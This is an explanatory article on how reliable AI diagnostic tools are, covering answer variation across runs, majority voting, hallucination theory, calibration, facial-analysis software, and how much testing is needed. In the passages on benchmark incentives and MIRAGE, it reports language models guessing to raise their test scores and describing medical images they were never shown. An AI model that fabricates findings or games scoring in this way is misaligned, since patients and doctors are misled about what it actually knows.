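General-purpose models vary more on difficult images. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran 94 multiple-choice cases 20 times each at temperature 1. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was between 0.73 and 0.80 for all four models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o.

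Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can differ greatly from the percentage of cases in which two runs agree. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes two runs of Doctorina, a clinical AI system, on 150 primary-care cases. The runs agreed in 85.3% of cases on whether the first diagnosis was right, with a kappa of 0.52. On a more lenient measure of success, they agreed in 94.0% of cases, but kappa was only 0.15. Nearly all the answers passed on that measure, so two unrelated runs would have agreed about 93% of the time.

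Some results are more reassuring. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) presented each clinical decision to 12 models ten times at temperature 1. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. However, each decision had only two options, which leaves less room for variation than naming one disease out of thousands.

An average score can hide the variation. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on sets of clinical questions. The overall score hardly changed, with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points, but in two of the comparisons only 80.9% and 84.5% of questions got the same score every time. The changes cancelled out across the test set, so a stable average doesn't mean that a patient would get the same answer each time.

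The evidence a model cites can be less stable than its answer. In Suzuki's tests, Claude Opus 5.5, accessed through Anthropic, changed its label on 11 of 70 prompts but cited different passages as evidence on 23. A reviewer who checks the cited evidence to confirm an answer may therefore see different evidence on another day.

Variation has more direct consequences when software can act on its own answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested models as agents that order tests and medications in a simulated record system, with five runs per task. At temperature 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B placed at least one order in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 28 of them, the difference involved a medical code, a recorded value, a medication or a dose. The benchmark results often didn't show this variation, because in 22 of the 43 tasks all five runs were recorded as the same failure. The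 models were small and failed most of the tasks, so the rates may not apply to stronger ones.

### What a majority vote can correct

If a single answer depends on chance, one remedy is to run the case several times and take the most common answer. How much this helps depends on how often the model gets that case right. With five independent runs, the right answer is the majority answer if at least three runs produce it.

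| Chance that one run is right | Chance that a majority of five is right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 10% | 1% |

For the case with a 70% chance, the probabilities of exactly three, four and five right answers are 31%, 36% and 17%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. At 30%, the same calculation gives 16%. Voting returns the model's usual answer more often, which helps when that answer is right and does harm when it is wrong.

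The right answer can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong answers are spread over many diseases. But as the number of runs grows, the answer the model produces most often will almost always win. In the invented example at temperature 1, a patient with disease B would get the right diagnosis in a third of single runs, but almost never from a vote across several hundred runs.

A model's average accuracy is not enough to predict whether voting will help or hurt overall. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right on half of its cases and a 30% chance on the other half. Voting will raise its accuracy on the first half and lower it by the same amount on the second, so its average will stay at 50%. A model that is right every time on 70% of cases and wrong every time on the rest will also gain nothing from voting.

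The results of Han and colleagues are consistent with this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 46 of the 94 cases right on its first run and 52 with a majority vote over 20 runs, a statistically significant improvement. The other three models showed no significant change. GPT-5 went from 63 to 64, GPT-4o from 41 to 44, and Gemini 3 Pro from 70 to 68.

Kızıltoprak and colleagues gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini written summaries of 105 patients with advanced gum disease, in three separate sessions per case, and took the majority answer. Claude and Gemini still assigned 14 cases to a milder stage than the specialists had. In all 14, the loss of attachment around the teeth met the threshold for the more severe stage, but the bone loss on the X-ray looked less advanced. Because the models misapplied the rule in the same kind of case, more sessions would probably have reproduced the mistake.

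Comparing repeated runs may be more useful for flagging unreliable answers than for choosing an answer by majority vote. Han and colleagues tested whether runs agreed more on right answers than on wrong ones. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had higher agreement about 79% of the time for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 58% for GPT-4o, which was not clearly better than chance. Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, reached a similar conclusion with seven open models. They recommend using disagreement to select answers for closer checking, but never treating agreement as proof, because a model can confidently repeat the same error.

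Running one model several times does not replace consulting several doctors. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, physicians often disagreed about a case on which each model gave nearly the same answer every time. Using different models gives more variety. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* reports that two runs of the same model agreed 90–100% of the time, while two different models agreed 79% of the time.

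On rare diseases, the differences between models are much larger. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a panel of language models the information available at a patient's first visit. Together, the models suggested an average of 26.7 different diagnoses per case, and two models' top-five lists typically had only one or two diseases in common. The researchers then trained a program to weigh the models' answers. It worked better than a simple vote and ranked the right disease first in 65.5% of cases, compared with 57.1% for GPT-5 alone. But when at least ten models had missed a diagnosis, the combined system found it in only 15.3% of cases. Different models can have the same gaps, particularly if they were trained on much the same literature.

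A model can be highly repeatable and still very inaccurate. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports a test on X-rays of injured hands, with five runs per case. GPT-5 Pro was right in all five runs for 46.2% of cases and wrong in all five for 21.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 15.4% and 53.8%. Both models were either always right or always wrong in just over two-thirds of cases, so a measure of consistency alone would have rated them about equal. For this reason, Gürses and Ceylan, in *Consistency over accuracy*, recommend that evaluations report how often a model is consistently wrong as well as how often it is consistently right.

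## Why language and image models give confident wrong answers

Random sampling explains why a model's answers vary, but not why GPT-5 Pro got about a fifth of the hand X-rays wrong in all five runs. An error that recurs in every run comes from what the model learned, or failed to learn, during training. For language models, the most developed explanation is statistical and links the error rate to the share of facts that appear only once in the training data.

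### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, asked how often a model would generate falsehoods even if its training text contained none. They considered arbitrary facts, which follow no rule, such as a stranger's birthday. A model can learn the rule for comparing two numbers and apply it to new pairs, but it cannot derive a birthday that is missing from its training data.

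Their argument uses an estimate that originated with Alan Turing and that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose that in a random collection of 1,000 case reports, 200 each describe a disease that appears in no other report. The estimated chance that the next report will describe a disease not yet in the collection is then 200 in 1,000, or 20%.

A language model's initial training, known as pretraining, fits its output to the frequencies in real text. Suppose 20% of real statements about birthdays concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training data. If a model matches this frequency, about 20% of its birthday statements will also concern such people. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so almost all of these statements will be false. They will be as fluent as the true ones, because nothing in the data distinguishes them.

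Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if its output matches real text in this way. Here the word concerns how often the model generates a statement, whereas elsewhere it describes how well stated confidence matches the share of right answers.

### Why generating is harder than recognising

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know". Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

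Their proof compares generating statements with sorting them into true and false. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones drawn from real text and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can take this test if the examiner counts a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible false statements. The researchers proved that

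share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share misclassified in the test − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *V* is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the cut-off and their total probability in real text.

The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. Each false statement that passes the cut-off has a more than 1/*E* chance of being the model's output, but it makes up only 1/(2*E*) of the test, because the *E* false statements share half of the test equally. True statements that fall below the cut-off also lead to errors. A calibrated model gives the statements below the cut-off about the same total probability as they have in real text. True statements can account for at most *V*/*E* of that total, so the rest goes to false ones.

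For arbitrary facts, the researchers derived a more specific result. Let *s* be the share of the *N* training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

They give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is lower. With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which leaves 18%. With a million examples, they subtract more than 12 points, and the minimum error rate drops below 8%. The researchers also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate barely exceeds *s*, so the bound is close to exact for large training sets.

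All of this assumes, for simplicity, that the training examples are independent draws from real text and contain no errors. It also assumes that each question has one right answer, which can be written only one way and is unrelated to the answers to other questions. The original version by Kalai and Vempala further assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Real text contains mistakes and many wordings of the same fact, which should raise the error rate, while patterns in the facts would lower it.

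The theorem also leaves many hallucinations unexplained. Researchers mention their publications on websites, in CVs and in one another's articles, so most titles should appear more than once, yet language models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Some errors have even less to do with missing facts. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, probably because it processes tokens rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which generates a chain of reasoning first, spelled the word out and correctly answered 1.

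### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, companies train their models further, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the models still guess because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

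This can give a less trustworthy model a higher score. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

Top-10 recall, the usual score for rare-disease software, has the same flaw. It doesn't penalize a program for the wrong diseases on its list, or for listing ten when the patient's record supports none.

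The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than *t* confident, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*) points, or 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. If a model has an 80% chance of being right, answering at the 75% threshold earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At the 90% threshold, the average is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should abstain.

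Kalai and colleagues tried this on four models with a simple safeguard: the model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The percentages below are derived from the scores they reported for SimpleQA when the question didn't mention a penalty.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard | No answer with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
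| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

With the safeguard, Gemini 3 Pro gave 19 fewer wrong answers and 10 fewer right ones per 100 questions. Many doctors would accept that exchange, but it would lower the model's score on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy. When the question included the scoring rules for errors and abstentions, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

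The experiment supports the argument's arithmetic better than its claim that tests led current models to guess. Nobody trained a model under the new scoring, so it is still unknown how much of the guessing comes from the tests. The researchers also concede that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A doctor asking about a rash, for example, doesn't state a penalty for a wrong answer, and the right penalty depends on what the doctor will do with the answer.

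### Abstaining and looking things up

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the research, argues that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when it is uncertain, and so disputes some writers' conclusion that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and the response "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Such a program would not be calibrated in their sense, and they argue that a finished model should not be either. The theorem describes models straight out of pretraining.

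Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough to stop a model from producing false statements. In Kalai and Vempala's original framework, any model that produces statements from outside its training data will, with high probability, produce false ones, and more training data alone does not prevent this. A diagnostic model can hardly avoid making new statements, since no training text describes the patient it is asked about. But the framework defines a fact purely by whether it occurs in the source of the training text, and the result assumes that the model has no information about which unseen statements are true. Medicine offers many clues, so the result applies less well to a patient's diagnosis than to an arbitrary fact such as a birthday.

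Theoretical results also depend heavily on the framework. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi and Wei, 2026) uses one in which an algorithm sees more and more valid sentences of an unknown language and has to generate new ones. For any list of candidate languages, even an infinite one, some algorithm will make only a finite number of errors. This result doesn't limit how many errors the algorithm makes before it stops making them, so it gives hospitals little practical reassurance.

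Models vary widely in how readily they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test that gave 57 models 200 invented microbe names and allowed them to answer "NA" for unknown species. The models classified the non-existent microbe in about a third of the answers. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5 nano, 2.5% for GPT-5 and 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. Yet GPT-5 left only 7% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered and got 44% wrong. The instructions differed, and rejecting an invented name may also be easier for a model than detecting that it has learned a real fact poorly. A model's success with fake diseases would therefore be weak evidence about its behaviour with obscure real ones.

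Another remedy is to let the model search for the answer. Searching reduces hallucinations, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, but a model that has learned to guess will still guess when the search finds nothing useful. Searching also does not prevent errors of calculation or reasoning, and it helps only if someone has recorded the fact. The comparison system in the MINT study could look things up but still seldom ranked an unfamiliar disease first.

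### How much of the field the training data covers

A detail such as the age at which one patient with a particular variant lost her hearing may appear in a single article, and thousands of rare diseases are known mainly from individual case reports. Such details are close to the arbitrary facts in the theorem. The link between a disease and its signs is less arbitrary, because genes whose proteins work together often cause similar diseases. Exomiser uses this pattern, and a language model could also learn it. The theorem therefore applies more directly to the supporting details in a model's answer, such as frequencies, ages and individual variants, than to the name of the disease.

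Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe RaDaR in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*. They built this open model, which has 32 billion parameters, by further training an existing language model on rare-disease cases. The 49,170 published reports of real cases they used covered only 3.5% of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million.

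To fill the gap, the team had language models write patient histories from the signs recorded for each disease in Orphanet and the HPO. The resulting 104,666 synthetic cases raised the coverage of these very rare diseases to 32.84%. The complete training set included 5,877 diseases, but nearly 2,000 others were missing because the databases did not record their signs.

Synthetic cases can't add medical knowledge that the databases lack. If a sign's recorded frequency rests on 43 patients, it is just as uncertain after a model has written 30 histories from it. The histories repeat every recorded sign many times in the training data, so a smaller share of facts appears only once. But the theorem assumes independent examples, so it gives no reason to expect that repeating one source will reduce errors. Any errors in the database, or details that the writing model made up, will be repeated too.

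The synthetic cases nevertheless helped. When Chen and colleagues added them to a smaller model's training data, its accuracy on diseases with no real training case rose by 7.31 percentage points. A model trained only on synthetic cases was about as accurate as one trained only on real cases (39.08% against 37.58%). The databases apparently already contained much of the information the model lacked, but in a form it had not learned to use. Adding more histories per disease improved accuracy steadily but slowly, by roughly 6% of its previous value for each doubling between 1 and 30 histories.

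RaDaR's coverage is not enough to calculate its hallucination rate. The underlying model had already learned from vast amounts of public text, which may describe diseases missing from the case reports. The bound is also very weak for small collections. For 49,170 examples, the term that depends on *N* is about 45 percentage points, so the theorem would guarantee some errors only if nearly half of the examples were one-offs.

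### Calibration error and stated confidence

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs a usable measure of its confidence, and a doctor needs the same measure to choose which suggestions to check. Researchers usually use the expected calibration error to summarise how far that confidence can be trusted. They group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The figures here are invented and describe a model that diagnosed 100 patients.

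| Stated confidence | Patients | Right diagnoses | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 25 points | 12.5 |

The calibration error is 15.5 percentage points. In the table, answers given with 95% confidence were no more accurate than those given with 80%, so a doctor who checked only the less confident half would miss 15 of the 32 errors.

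A model's confidence can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. The same model got 68 of its 100 diagnoses right, so it would have an error of zero if it reported 68% for every patient, but that figure would not help anyone find the wrong diagnoses. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as Han and colleagues did with the agreement between repeated runs.

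The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. Omar and colleagues did this in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025), testing 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions from five medical specialties. GPT-4o, the most accurate, got 74% right and reported an average confidence of 63%. The much smaller Qwen2-7B got 46% right and reported an average confidence of 76%. No model's average confidence was more than 5.4 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so a doctor could have learned very little from the figure. These were exam questions, and the models are now old.

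The SimpleQA experiment provides newer evidence from outside medicine. Kalai and colleagues told four models, in effect, to answer only if they were more than 75% or 90% sure. Without the safeguard, every model scored below zero at both thresholds, so it would have scored better by never answering. A negative score at the 75% threshold means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers given were right. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

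One reason may be the training that follows pretraining. In measurements OpenAI published in 2023, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers, and clearly less well calibrated afterwards. A model's internal probabilities can therefore be more informative before this training than after it. They are also hard to use for free-text diagnoses, because one disease can have several names and the model divides its probability among them.

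There is still little research on current models and rare diseases. Only five of the 21 sources in the scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* were empirical studies or evaluations of models. The calibration error in the RaDaR study concerns the confidence of the doctors who used the model, not the model's own confidence.

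Individual successes cannot show whether an AI's stated probabilities are accurate. A Wall Street Journal article, published in Hebrew by the Israeli newspaper Globes, describes a 77-year-old man who came to the Mayo Clinic with shortness of breath. His doctors suspected heart failure, but an AI analysis of his electrocardiogram gave a 98% probability of cardiac amyloidosis, a rare and serious disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. The nurse practitioner doubted the result until further imaging confirmed it. The patient benefited, but one correct answer could have occurred whether the true accuracy was 98% or 60%. To check the figure, the clinic would have to follow up many patients with similar scores, including those who turned out not to have the disease.

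### How facial-analysis software ranks syndromes

Many genetic syndromes affect the shape of the face, and experienced geneticists can sometimes recognise one at a glance. Face2Gene, an application for health professionals, tries to do the same from a photograph. The article in Globes describes Oliver Hinken, a boy from Long Island whose speech, walking and growth were delayed. Doctors had told his mother he would catch up. After she uploaded his photograph, Face2Gene reported a close match with a form of trichorhinophalangeal syndrome, which affects the hair, nose and bones. Genetic tests confirmed the diagnosis and showed that his mother also had the syndrome.

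DeepGestalt, the algorithm that Face2Gene's developers published in 2019, first finds the face and landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, then rotates and scales the picture to a standard position. It cuts the face into regions, and a neural network gives each region a score for every syndrome on a fixed list. The program then combines the scores into a ranking. The developers trained it on more than 17,000 photographs of patients with over 200 syndromes. In their test on 502 photographs, it ranked the right syndrome in the first ten in 91% of cases, but the test covered only syndromes that it had been trained on. The 91% figure is now mainly of historical interest.

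GestaltMatcher, which researchers introduced in 2022, removes the fixed list. Its network turns each face into a long series of numbers, and the program looks for diagnosed patients whose numbers are most similar. It measures similarity by the angle between two series, which it treats as arrows in space. With only two numbers per face, suppose a new patient has (0.8, 0.6) and three diagnosed patients have the following values:

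| Diagnosed patient | Numbers | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syndrome A | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Syndrome B | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.80 |
| Syndrome C | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 |

The program ranks syndrome A first. A single photograph of a diagnosed patient is enough to add a disease to the search without new training, which is a great advantage when only a handful of patients exist. However, there is always a nearest neighbour, so someone with no syndrome would also get a ranked list. A similarity of 0.96 also does not mean a 96% chance of having the disease.

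Neither calculation involves a random draw, so the software gives the same result each time for the same photograph, but it can still be wrong about unfamiliar faces. The network learns which differences matter from its training photographs. If most of them show people of European ancestry, it may treat a feature that is common in another population as a sign of disease, or miss a sign that looks different in that population.

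Lumaka and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in 2017, when they compared children with Down syndrome in Belgium and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Face2Gene recognised the syndrome in 80% of the Belgian children but only about 37% of the Congolese children. After the software was trained with photographs of Congolese children, the Congolese rate rose to about 95%. The software has since changed, but the reason for the difference still applies to any population or syndrome with few photographs. For an extremely rare disease, every known patient may come from a few families.

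Age can cause similar errors. The typical features of a syndrome may fade or become coarser as a child grows up, so a collection of photographs mostly of children does not represent adults well. The way a photograph is taken can also affect the result. A phone held close to the face makes the nose look larger relative to the ears, and shadows or a tilted head can change the apparent shape of the eyes. A second photograph from a different camera may therefore be a better check than submitting the first one again.

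Doctors can often spot such problems if they know what to look for. According to Globes, the geneticist who helped confirm the Hinkens' diagnoses said that AI tools still make mistakes and are better at suggesting possibilities than at making a diagnosis.

### Models that describe findings the image does not show

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in sentences. One part of the model turns the image into a series of numbers, which the language model processes along with the question. Each word of the answer depends partly on the image and partly on what usually follows in similar texts. If the question mentions fever and a cough, the model is more likely to report pneumonia, even when the X-ray looks normal.

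As a result, a vision-language model can describe a finding the patient does not have, such as a cleft palate, in the vocabulary of an expert report, and then use it to justify a diagnosis. DeepGestalt and GestaltMatcher can rank the wrong syndrome first, but they cannot make this error because they do not write descriptions of findings.

Asadi and colleagues demonstrated an extreme form of this in *MIRAGE* (2026) by asking leading models about medical images without supplying any. The models often described the missing images in detail, including signs of disease, and reasoned from those descriptions. They scored markedly lower when the researchers openly told them to guess without an image than when the prompt implied that there was one.

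A model can have this problem and still score well on tests. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues removed the images from medical benchmark questions and found that leading models still often chose the right answer. The wording of the question and the answer options can contain enough clues for a good guess. A high score therefore does not show that the model used the image, and its description of the image may be wrong even if its diagnosis is right.

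Poor image processing probably explains these errors better than the theory of rare facts does. On this account, the model reads the image poorly and relies instead on text patterns from its training. Kalai and Vempala distinguish falsehoods about the world from statements that contradict a document given to the model. They see no statistical reason why a model must make the second kind of error, since it could check its answer against the document. An X-ray is similar, because the evidence is in the input. Better image processing could therefore reduce these errors even if the model learned nothing more about rare diseases.

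If a hospital uses a vision-language model to turn photographs or scans into HPO terms, a program such as LIRICAL will treat a sign the model invented as a real observation, and a single wrong sign can make the right diagnosis look very unlikely. Every step the program showed of its calculation would be correct, so only someone who went back to the image, such as a radiologist, could catch the error.

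## How much testing shows that a diagnostic system is reliable

A hospital deciding whether to use a diagnostic system needs to know how often it will be wrong across all its patients. Engineers can investigate this by reading, reviewing or, occasionally, formally verifying the code. These methods can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Engineers can also run the system on cases with known answers and count the mistakes. A generative model has no explicit diagnostic rules to read, so most of the evidence about its reliability has to come from this kind of testing, which makes the number of test cases important.

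### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a hospital wants to know how often a model reports a sign that is not in the patient's record. It runs the model on *n* records and finds no such errors. If the model makes this error with probability *p* on each record, independently of the others, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an error rate of 1% and 300 records, that is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. A model with an error rate of 1% or more would pass this test less than 5% of the time, so statisticians say that the result supports a rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

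To get the general rule, set (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support an error rate below 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 records without a failure. If the model fails during the test, the hospital would need more records.

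| Failures in the test | Records needed to support "under 1%" | Records needed to support "under 1 in 10,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 47,500 |
| 2 | 630 | 63,000 |

The rule applies to experience as well as to planned tests. The Tyler centre had treated 500 patients safely with the Therac-25. Even if those patients had been a fair sample, their treatment would have supported only the conclusion that the accident rate was below about 1 in 170 patients.

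Testers can easily overestimate how many of their tests are independent. Running a deterministic program on the same record again adds no new evidence, and running a generative model again measures its repeatability on that record, not its error rate on others. Three hundred records from a few families, or from one clinic whose doctors all write in the same style, provide less evidence than 300 independent records.

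The rule of three applies when a test finds no failures, and diagnostic systems name the wrong disease too often for that to be likely. The rule is more useful for specific, dangerous errors, such as invented findings. Measuring ordinary accuracy requires enough cases for a precise estimate. If a system gets 65 of 100 cases right, its true accuracy could be between about 55% and 74%, so a test of that size can't reliably separate two systems that differ by five percentage points.

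### Diseases with a few dozen patients

Many rare diseases do not have enough patients for a convincing test. If doctors have described 30 people with a disease, and a program recognises all 30, it could still miss about one in ten future patients. If the developers used 20 of the 30 to train the program, only 10 remain for testing, and a perfect score on those would leave a possible miss rate of 26%. (The rule of three gives 30%, because the approximation gets worse for small numbers.)

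Researchers can pool diseases to get a larger test. A perfect score on 3,000 patients, three for each of 1,000 diseases, would support an average miss rate below 1 in 1,000. But for any single disease, three successes are compatible with a miss rate as high as 63%. The pooled result rules out miss rates that high for many of the diseases, but a few might still have them, and the result doesn't show which.

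### Why testing cannot show extremely low failure rates

Aircraft engineers face a more extreme version of the problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. That is more than a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

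The two NASA researchers also examined ways around this, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In data from an earlier experiment, six bug fixes had reduced one program's failure rate from 98% to less than 0.1% per input. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

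Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently. If they do, and each fails once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers may find the same parts of a problem difficult. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and two or more versions failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict.

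A feasible test can easily miss joint failures. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version of a program fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low. The same mistake is possible with a panel of language models.

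Butler and Finelli allow one exception. A system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly could in principle reach very high levels of reliability in a reasonable time. At one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing would take 16 days instead of a million years. Diagnostic software is closer to this exception than to flight control, since it handles one patient at a time and a computer can run thousands of stored cases overnight.

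Someone also has to know the right answer to each case, which can take years of investigation for rare diseases. If a program never made a given error on the 5,213 cases that Reese and colleagues assembled, that would show only that the error's rate was below about 1 in 1,700. This is much weaker than the standard for aircraft, but it may be enough for a tool whose suggestions people check. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability.

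### What civil aviation asks for instead

Aviation authorities rely mainly on DO-178C, a 2011 standard for airborne software, rather than expecting manufacturers to prove a software failure rate by testing. The standard assigns software to one of five levels according to how serious a failure would be. At the highest level, where a failure could cause a crash, the manufacturer has to meet 71 objectives. The second-lowest level has 26 objectives and the lowest has none.

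Many of the objectives concern traceability. Engineers must be able to link every requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. At the highest level, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, three tests are enough for a hospital program that gives a warning if a patient's potassium is high and the blood sample is undamaged. The first test uses high potassium and an undamaged sample, which should trigger the warning. The other two each change one condition, to normal potassium or a damaged sample, and should not trigger it.

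This kind of evidence is hard to produce for a neural network. Its code mostly repeats the same arithmetic, so a single patient's case can run nearly every line. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, and no requirement corresponds to a single parameter.

A developer can meet DO-178C's objectives without measuring how often the software fails. People trust the standard partly because aircraft whose makers followed it have a good record.

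### Why a learned model's test results transfer less well

The rule of three doesn't depend on how a system works, so it is as valid for a language model as for Exomiser. It applies only to new cases drawn from the same source as the test cases. For cases from other sources, engineers need some reason to think the system will perform as it did in testing.

The code of rule-based software often gives a reason to expect that untested cases will turn out like tested ones. If a program compares potassium with a limit, its programmer can test a value just below the limit and one just above it, and be fairly confident about the rest. The output of such programs can also change abruptly, as Exomiser's rarity score does at a frequency of 2%, but someone who reads the formula can find that boundary. Nobody chose where the boundaries lie in a neural network. Researchers showed in 2013 that imperceptibly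 small changes to a photograph could change an image classifier's answer. A neural network's correct result for one patient is therefore weaker evidence that it will be right about a very similar patient than the same result from rule-based software would be.

Test-set contamination can make results look better than they are. It occurs when a model's training data included the test cases or close copies of them. Suppose the training data included 80 of 200 test cases, and the model diagnoses 95% of those correctly but only 40% of the others. It will score 62%, although a new patient has a 40% chance of a correct diagnosis. Contamination is a particular risk with published case reports because the article usually contains the answer, and a language model may have been trained on it. Rule-based programs can have a similar problem, since curators may have compiled a disease's profile from the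 same articles that supply the test patients.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that test data be independent of the model's training data and generally come from several hospitals or other sites. It also separates test data from "tuning" data, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. A developer who tries 20 versions on the same test cases and keeps the best has used those cases as tuning data, even if no version was trained on them. Hospitals can test a model on cases that are unpublished or that appeared after its training ended, but they usually cannot inspect a commercial model's training data to confirm that a case is new.

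Unpublished cases are also harder because a hospital record contains everything that happened to the patient, while the author of a case report normally knows the diagnosis and selects the signs that matter. For *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 1,000 patients in a public collection of hospital records, and medical students confirmed a rare disease in 145 of them. Software extracted about 128 HPO terms per patient, eight times the average in the cases that Reese and colleagues assembled. The best of five open models included the right disease in its first ten suggestions for only 40% of the confirmed diagnoses. Scores were about 35% lower than in an earlier study, and the models did better on patients whose signs overlapped more with the disease's standard profile.

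Part of that gap probably has other causes. The models were old and fairly small, and the two studies used different patients. A doctor would also leave out many of the 128 terms before asking for a diagnosis. The study still gives a hospital good reason to test a system on its own records. Finding suitable patients takes work, because more than half of Orphanet's disease codes have no direct equivalent in ICD, the coding system hospitals commonly use.

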